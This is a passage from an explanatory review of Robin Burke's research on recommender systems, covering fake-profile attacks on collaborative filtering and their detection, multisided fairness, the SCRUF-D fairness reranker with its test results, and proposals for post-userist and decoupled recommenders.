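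Williams and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They attacked 50 films, one at a time, and averaged the results. User-based collaborative filtering was the most vulnerable method. It finds people with ratings similar to the user's, and can count fake profiles among them. Item-based collaborative filtering was less vulnerable. It compares films using everyone's ratings, and an attacker can add fake ratings but cannot remove the genuine ones.

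Item-based filtering was also vulnerable. In one simulation, the fake profiles imitated fans of horror films and made up only 1% of the user base, or about ten accounts. They raised the item-based prediction for the promoted film by 0.6 points on the five-point scale among real horror fans. The average effect on all users was unremarkable, so an operator who watched only the overall figures could have missed the attack.

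A third algorithm did better than both. It used a statistical method called probabilistic latent semantic analysis to sort users into overlapping groups with similar tastes, and based its predictions on the groups instead of on individual profiles, so a few fake accounts had little direct influence. The prediction shift levelled off once the fake profiles exceeded 5% of the user base, whereas under item-based filtering it kept growing. According to Williams and colleagues, the algorithm was more robust without being less accurate.

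Hybrids offered another defence, since an attacker who can falsify one source of data may not control the others. Burke and colleagues gave Google as an example. A page stuffed with misleading keywords might fool a search engine that analysed only text, but Google also analysed how other pages linked to that page. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), the group's fuller journal article, concluded cautiously that hybrid algorithms "may provide a higher degree of robustness".

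### Detecting the fakes

The group also tried to find fake profiles and exclude them from the calculations. Williams and colleagues added simulated fakes to a set of genuine profiles and trained a program to tell them apart. One clue was how far a profile's ratings departed from each film's average. The program divided each difference by the number of ratings the film had received, then added these up. A rating two points from the average contributes 0.2 if the film has ten ratings, but 0.005 if it has 400. Fakes tend to score differently from genuine profiles because an attacker rarely knows the rating patterns of the whole system.

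Some honest users also have unusual tastes, and collaborative filtering is good at serving them. In his DePaul thesis, *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006), Williams accepted that classifying every profile correctly was probably unrealistic. He aimed instead to reduce the harm from attacks with a detector that did little harm itself. The alternative, making registration harder, would drive away users whose ratings the system needed.

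The argument for detection was that, because the detector learned to recognise the most effective known attacks, an attacker could avoid it only by using less effective profiles. The attacker would then need more profiles to get the same result, and many new accounts appearing suddenly are easier to notice. But attackers don't have to follow known patterns, so Williams also experimented with disguised attacks and with ways of spotting unusual changes in ratings over time. All these attacks were simulated, so it remains unclear how well the defences would work against someone who was adapting to them.

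Williams argued that no collaborative system could be completely immune to manipulation while new profiles could affect its output. Researchers still actively study the problem, often under the name "data poisoning". Papers that cite *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* include a 2024 survey of poisoning attacks and countermeasures, and a paper from that year's RecSys conference on training recommenders to resist such attacks.

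## Fairness to users, providers and others

Fake profiles harm the readers who get bad suggestions and the honest authors whose books lose their places to the promoted book. A recommender can treat both groups unfairly even without an attacker. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, classified such cases by who needs protection.

C-fairness (C for "consumers") concerns the people who receive recommendations. Burke's example is a credit card company that recommends credit offers. All the offers come from one bank, so there are no competing sellers to favour, but the system might show members of a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, worse offers than other customers get.

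P-fairness is fairness to providers, the people or firms whose items the system recommends. Burke's main example is Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums without interest to entrepreneurs, mostly in developing countries. The lenders are in effect donors, and their biases affect which borrowers get money. A craft marketplace such as Etsy may also want new sellers to get a reasonable share of recommendations before they have many customers.

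CP-fairness covers both consumers and providers. For example, a rental site may want to show minority and white applicants similar properties, and to refer well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

Personalisation makes fairness harder to judge. Comparing outcomes is fairly simple when everyone wants the same thing, such as approval for a loan. But one job seeker may accept lower pay for a shorter commute, so a difference in salary between two people's recommendations is not necessarily unfair. Ignoring gender does not solve the problem. If men click more optimistically on highly paid jobs, collaborative filtering may show men more of those jobs, even with no record of anyone's gender.

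Providers also have to wait for a suitable user to turn up. Good candidates for a job at a small minority-owned firm may visit the site only rarely, so the system has to recognise them when they do. Requiring every list to include some protected firms is not enough, because the system could comply by recommending the same few firms to everyone.

Burke suggested an auction in artificial money. Half of a total budget B would go to the p protected providers and half to the q others, so each protected provider would receive B/(2p) and each of the others B/(2q). With a budget of 1,800 credits, 10 protected providers would get 90 each and 90 others would get 10 each. Providers would bid for places in users' lists, and bid more for a well-matched user. The paper does not test the auction, but Burke's later work kept the idea that a system should ration its opportunities to be fair.

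### From two sides to many stakeholders

Burke was already working with Himan Abdollahpouri and Mobasher on a broader idea, multistakeholder recommendation. *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, a later survey by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, counts as stakeholders both the parties that recommendations affect and those that can influence them. The main stakeholders are users, providers and the company running the system, but a food delivery app's suggestions also affect its drivers, whose routes depend on which restaurants get the orders.

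Companies already took such interests into account, for instance by promoting more profitable products, but academic researchers mostly did not. Abdollahpouri and colleagues trace this gap partly to the field's first systems, including Burke's restaurant recommender, which were not involved in sales. They also object to judging a system by one average over all users, because a good average can hide poor results for people with unusual tastes.

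Popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items too often, is one cause of such results. In a 2019 paper, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher divided film viewers into three groups by their interest in popular films. Many algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to the group that preferred obscure ones.

Providers can lose out too. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026), which Burke co-wrote, simulated users who received five recommendations a day for 30 days. The users' tastes were based on real data about films, books and video games, with one genre in each dataset chosen as the niche. Each provider's score depended on how many clicks its items received. With a single general recommender, developers of platform games, the niche genre,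 averaged between 1.5 and 1.7, depending on the algorithm, while other developers averaged between 7.5 and 9.3. Niche film studios also scored much lower than other studios, but niche book providers did about as well as the rest.

The simulation does not isolate popularity bias as the cause. Only about 2% of the simulated gamers liked platform games best, so low demand may explain part of the gap.

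### How SCRUF-D works

Burke's most developed answer to competing claims of fairness is SCRUF-D, short for Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic. He built it with Nicholas Mattei of Tulane University, Amy Voida and Amanda Aird of Colorado, and others. The National Science Foundation supported the work, partly through 2021 grants to the Colorado and Tulane researchers. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, by Aird, Farastu and colleagues, is the main account of the system. It appeared online in November 2024 and in a journal issue in 2025.

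SCRUF-D works by reranking, which means reordering a finished list of recommendations without retraining the model. Each fairness concern has its own "agent", which here means a small set of scoring functions and has nothing to do with chatbots. The agent calculates three things:

- **Fairness (m)** measures how well recent recommendations have served its concern, from 0 to 1.
- **Compatibility (c)** measures how suitable the current user is for promoting the concern, also from 0 to 1. A lender who has funded loans in many regions is a better prospect for a loan in a neglected region than someone who lends only in Central America.
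- **Preference** gives each item a score according to how much it would help.

An allocation rule then decides which agents act for this user. The Weighted rule uses all of them and gives each a weight proportional to (1 − m) × c, so an agent has more influence when its fairness score is low and the user is receptive. The Lottery rule picks one agent at random, using the same numbers as probabilities. The Least Fair rule picks the agent with the lowest fairness score and ignores the user's tastes. Finally, a social choice rule combines the agents' preferences with the recommender's list.

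Suppose a lender visits Kiva and the recommender suggests three loans. The Health agent favours loans for health care, and the Africa agent favours loans to African borrowers. Both agents come from an example in the paper's 2023 preprint, but the numbers are invented. Health loans have done reasonably well lately, so the Health agent's fairness is 0.8, and its compatibility with this lender is 0.5. The Africa agent's fairness is 0.5, and its compatibility is 0.6.

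The Health agent gets (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 and the Africa agent gets (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3, a ratio of one to three. If the recommender keeps three quarters of the total weight, the agents share the remaining quarter, with 0.0625 for Health and 0.1875 for Africa.

| Loan | Recommender's score | Health agent | Africa agent | Result under Rescore | Result under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop, Lebanon | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.63 |
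| Clinic, Guatemala | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Farm, Kenya | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The Rescore rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The farm gets 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1875, or about 0.49, and moves from last place to first. The cascade in EntreeC could not have done this, because it only broke ties.

The Borda rule uses only rankings. A loan gets two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Tied loans share their points, and the weights apply as before. The shop, the recommender's first choice, now wins easily and the original order stands. The choice of voting rule can determine whether an agent has any effect.

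If the farm appears at the top, the Africa agent's fairness score rises and the agent's weight falls for the next lender. When every agent reports a score of 1, none takes part and the user gets the recommender's own list.

### The tests and the cost in accuracy

Aird and colleagues tested all three allocation rules with four social choice rules. Besides Rescore and Borda, they used Copeland, which compares items in pairs and counts each one's wins, and Ranked Pairs, which gives priority to the most decisive of those wins. They also ran two earlier methods for handling several fairness concerns, OFair and Multi-FR.

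In one dataset, 6,040 MovieLens users had given about a million ratings to 3,900 films. The researchers wanted 28% of recommendations to be films with non-English scripts and 12% to be films with female writers and directors. In the table below, a fairness score of 1 means a group reached its target. Accuracy is nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system places items the user chose near the top.

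| Method | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | Non-English films | Films by women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.0331 | – | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Lottery and Rescore | 0.0327 | −1% | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| Weighted and Ranked Pairs | 0.0316 | −5% | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Lottery and Copeland | 0.0297 | −10% | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| OFair | 0.0261 | −21% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Multi-FR | 0.0076 | −77% | 1.08 | 1.72 |

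The losses of 5% or less partly reflect the method, because the researchers looked for the fairest setting within that limit. Nine of the twelve combinations could meet it. The other three lost about 10%, and all of them paired Copeland or Ranked Pairs with a rule that picks a single agent. With only two participants, whichever has more weight wins every comparison, so no compromise is possible.

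Even the better combinations left films by women far below their target. A score of 0.39 means these films made up just under 5% of recommendations, up from about 1%.

The other real dataset came from Kiva and covered 110,371 lending actions by 4,005 lenders. The protected groups were large loans and loans to the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. Eleven of the twelve combinations brought both groups almost exactly to their targets, and accuracy rose from 0.0074 to between 0.0080 and 0.0090.

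SCRUF-D may simply have been improving a poor list, so this result does not show that fairness can be increased without losing accuracy. The underlying recommender was of a type known for popularity bias, and by itself it gave one of the groups only 4% of its target exposure. Multi-FR, which produces its own recommendations, reached an accuracy of 0.0262 on the same data, although it was much less fair.

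A third test used 1,500 artificial users who arrived in three waves with different tastes. Aird and colleagues added up the shortfall in fairness after each user and report that SCRUF-D reduced the total at least tenfold compared with the recommender alone. But the worse-off group's overall exposure rose only from 13% to 19% of its target.

The researchers found that plain Rescore was often as good as the more elaborate rules. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that different kinds of rules produce consistently different trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. All the experiments in the main paper used only two agents with the same definition of fairness. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) have since combined several definitions in one system.

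Exposure is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since a borrower gains nothing if lenders see the loan and ignore it. The burden also falls unevenly on users. Someone with narrow mainstream tastes, whom the researchers call "bossy", is incompatible with every agent and keeps a fully personalised list, while more open-minded users accept slightly worse ones. The researchers suggest that a system might require a minimum contribution from everyone.

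### Who decides what is fair

SCRUF-D can balance only the concerns that someone has given it. According to *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, the system "does not solve the political part of fairness" but makes that part more visible. Someone still has to choose the agents, the measures and the voting rule. The designers accept this and warn that the system has no built-in idea of fairness and could not detect an agent designed to do harm.

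Their answer is to consult the people involved before building any agents. Interviews with Kiva's stakeholders gave at least some support to seven possible concerns, which rest on different principles. Large loans might deserve promotion as a reward, because they often go to cooperatives and do a lot of local good. Loans to borrowers in poorly funded countries might deserve it as compensation. Consultation can reveal such disagreements, but it does not determine how much weight each principle should have.

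The necessary design work also puts off other researchers. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) describes SCRUF-D as close in spirit to its own method but leaves it out of the experiments, because including it would have required designing and calibrating scoring functions for each concern in four datasets.

Commercial teams face the same choices on a larger scale. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. One said there was no "compelling" standard procedure for deciding trade-offs between groups. Another had thousands of groups to consider and thought it nearly impossible to treat them all equally. Teams typically wrote more than five new fairness measures for a project.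 Most interviewees could decide whether to follow the advice of their company's fairness specialists.

The sample was small and the interviews took place in 2022, so practice may have changed. The interviews support Burke's premise that several kinds of fairness matter at once in real systems. They also show that experiments with two protected groups are very different from conditions in these companies, where people said they had little time for fairness work of any kind.

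In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to list the stakeholders, ask what each group values, turn those values into specific goals, and only then choose measures. On a music service, the list could include songwriters, who earn royalties when someone else's recording of their song is played, and concert venues, whose ticket sales depend on which artists listeners discover. A songwriter may want recognition, which an evaluator could measure partly by how often their songs appear in playlists.

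This only partly solves the practitioners' problem. The usual research datasets contain little or no information about providers, and companies are often reluctant to discuss whose interests their recommendations serve. Better measures also don't resolve the conflicts. If a service earns more from hits while lesser-known artists need an audience, an evaluation can show what each side gains or loses, but someone must still choose between their interests.

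Burke thinks that the people affected should share in that choice. *Recommending With, Not For*, a paper he published in August 2025 with Ekstrand, Razi and three other co-authors, warns that recommenders can "entrench established players" and proposes designing them together with users, creators and others. It argues that asking a focus group for its opinion is not enough. In the fullest version of the proposal, participants have an equal say in the system's goals, its data, the tests it must pass and whether it should be deployed, and they may conclude that no recommender is needed.

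The authors admit that this will be difficult. Most participants will not be experts in statistical measures, and nobody can judge fairness to providers by looking at a single list. Different groups will also want different things. The authors leave the details of resolving those conflicts to each project. They expect the approach to start with small systems, such as one an artists' collective might commission to help patrons find its members' work.

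### Looking beyond the user

Burke has long doubted that a recommender should just give users what they want. In his 2017 paper he wrote that "total obedience to user preference is not always risk-free or desirable". He and the independent scholar Morgan Sylvester took this further in a short 2024 manifesto, *Post-Userist Recommender Systems*. They call an approach "userist" if it considers only the relationship between the system and its user. The term draws on earlier work by Eric Baumer and Jed Brubaker.

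Their argument is mainly economic. A streaming service has to share its revenue with the people who make its music. If it can generate music instead, it can replace those payments with spending on software and servers, so it has a financial reason to reduce the role of human creators. A userist approach provides no grounds for objecting, because in both cases the listener gets tracks that suit their taste. They conclude that "userist recommendation has run its course", at least for digital goods. They exclude things like restaurants and apartments, which AI cannot yet generate.

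In their view, recommenders can still connect creators and audiences in a way that generated media cannot. "Post-userist" research would study how well systems build and maintain these relationships, give creators their own ways to interact with the system, and involve communities in running it. This goes further than multistakeholder recommendation, which adds parties to the evaluation but does not necessarily consider how they relate to one another.

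The financial incentive seems real, but the claim that a userist system cannot distinguish human-made music from generated music is too strong. Some listeners may care whether a person made the music. If they skip generated tracks, even a system that considers only its users will learn to avoid those tracks. This objection is weaker if listeners do not know which tracks are generated, and Burke and Sylvester say platforms tend to hide generated work behind invented artists.

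Burke's 2026 work on governance looks at who should control the recommendation algorithm. Under "algorithmic pluralism", users of a platform could choose among recommenders from competing developers. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025), a simulation study, found that such a market greatly helped users with niche tastes, with little loss to mainstream users. Buhayh and colleagues then asked what should happen to users' data after they switch recommenders. European data protection law gives people a right to transfer their data, but companies may not want to share it with rivals.

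They added a specialist recommender for the niche genre to their simulation and compared four policies for the user's profile, which the old recommender could keep to itself, delete, hand over completely, or share with the new one. They tried each policy with three algorithms on three datasets. Niche users did better than with a single recommender in 35 of the 36 cases, with changes ranging from a 4% loss to a 192% gain. Mainstream users did slightly worse in most cases, with a maximum loss of 26%.

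Surprisingly, niche users generally gained most when they could not take their profiles with them. The paper's explanation is that many curious mainstream users also tried the specialist recommender. When they brought their profiles, they filled the system with information unrelated to the niche.

The gains for niche users result partly from the simulation's design, which scored recommendations by how well they matched a user's favourite genres and had the specialist recommender offer only items from the niche. The simulation is better evidence for the narrower finding that a market of this kind can work without shared data. Burke and his co-authors still support people's right to move and delete their data, for reasons other than accuracy. But they write that "there may be no reason to wait for cooperation from platforms" before starting to build such a market.
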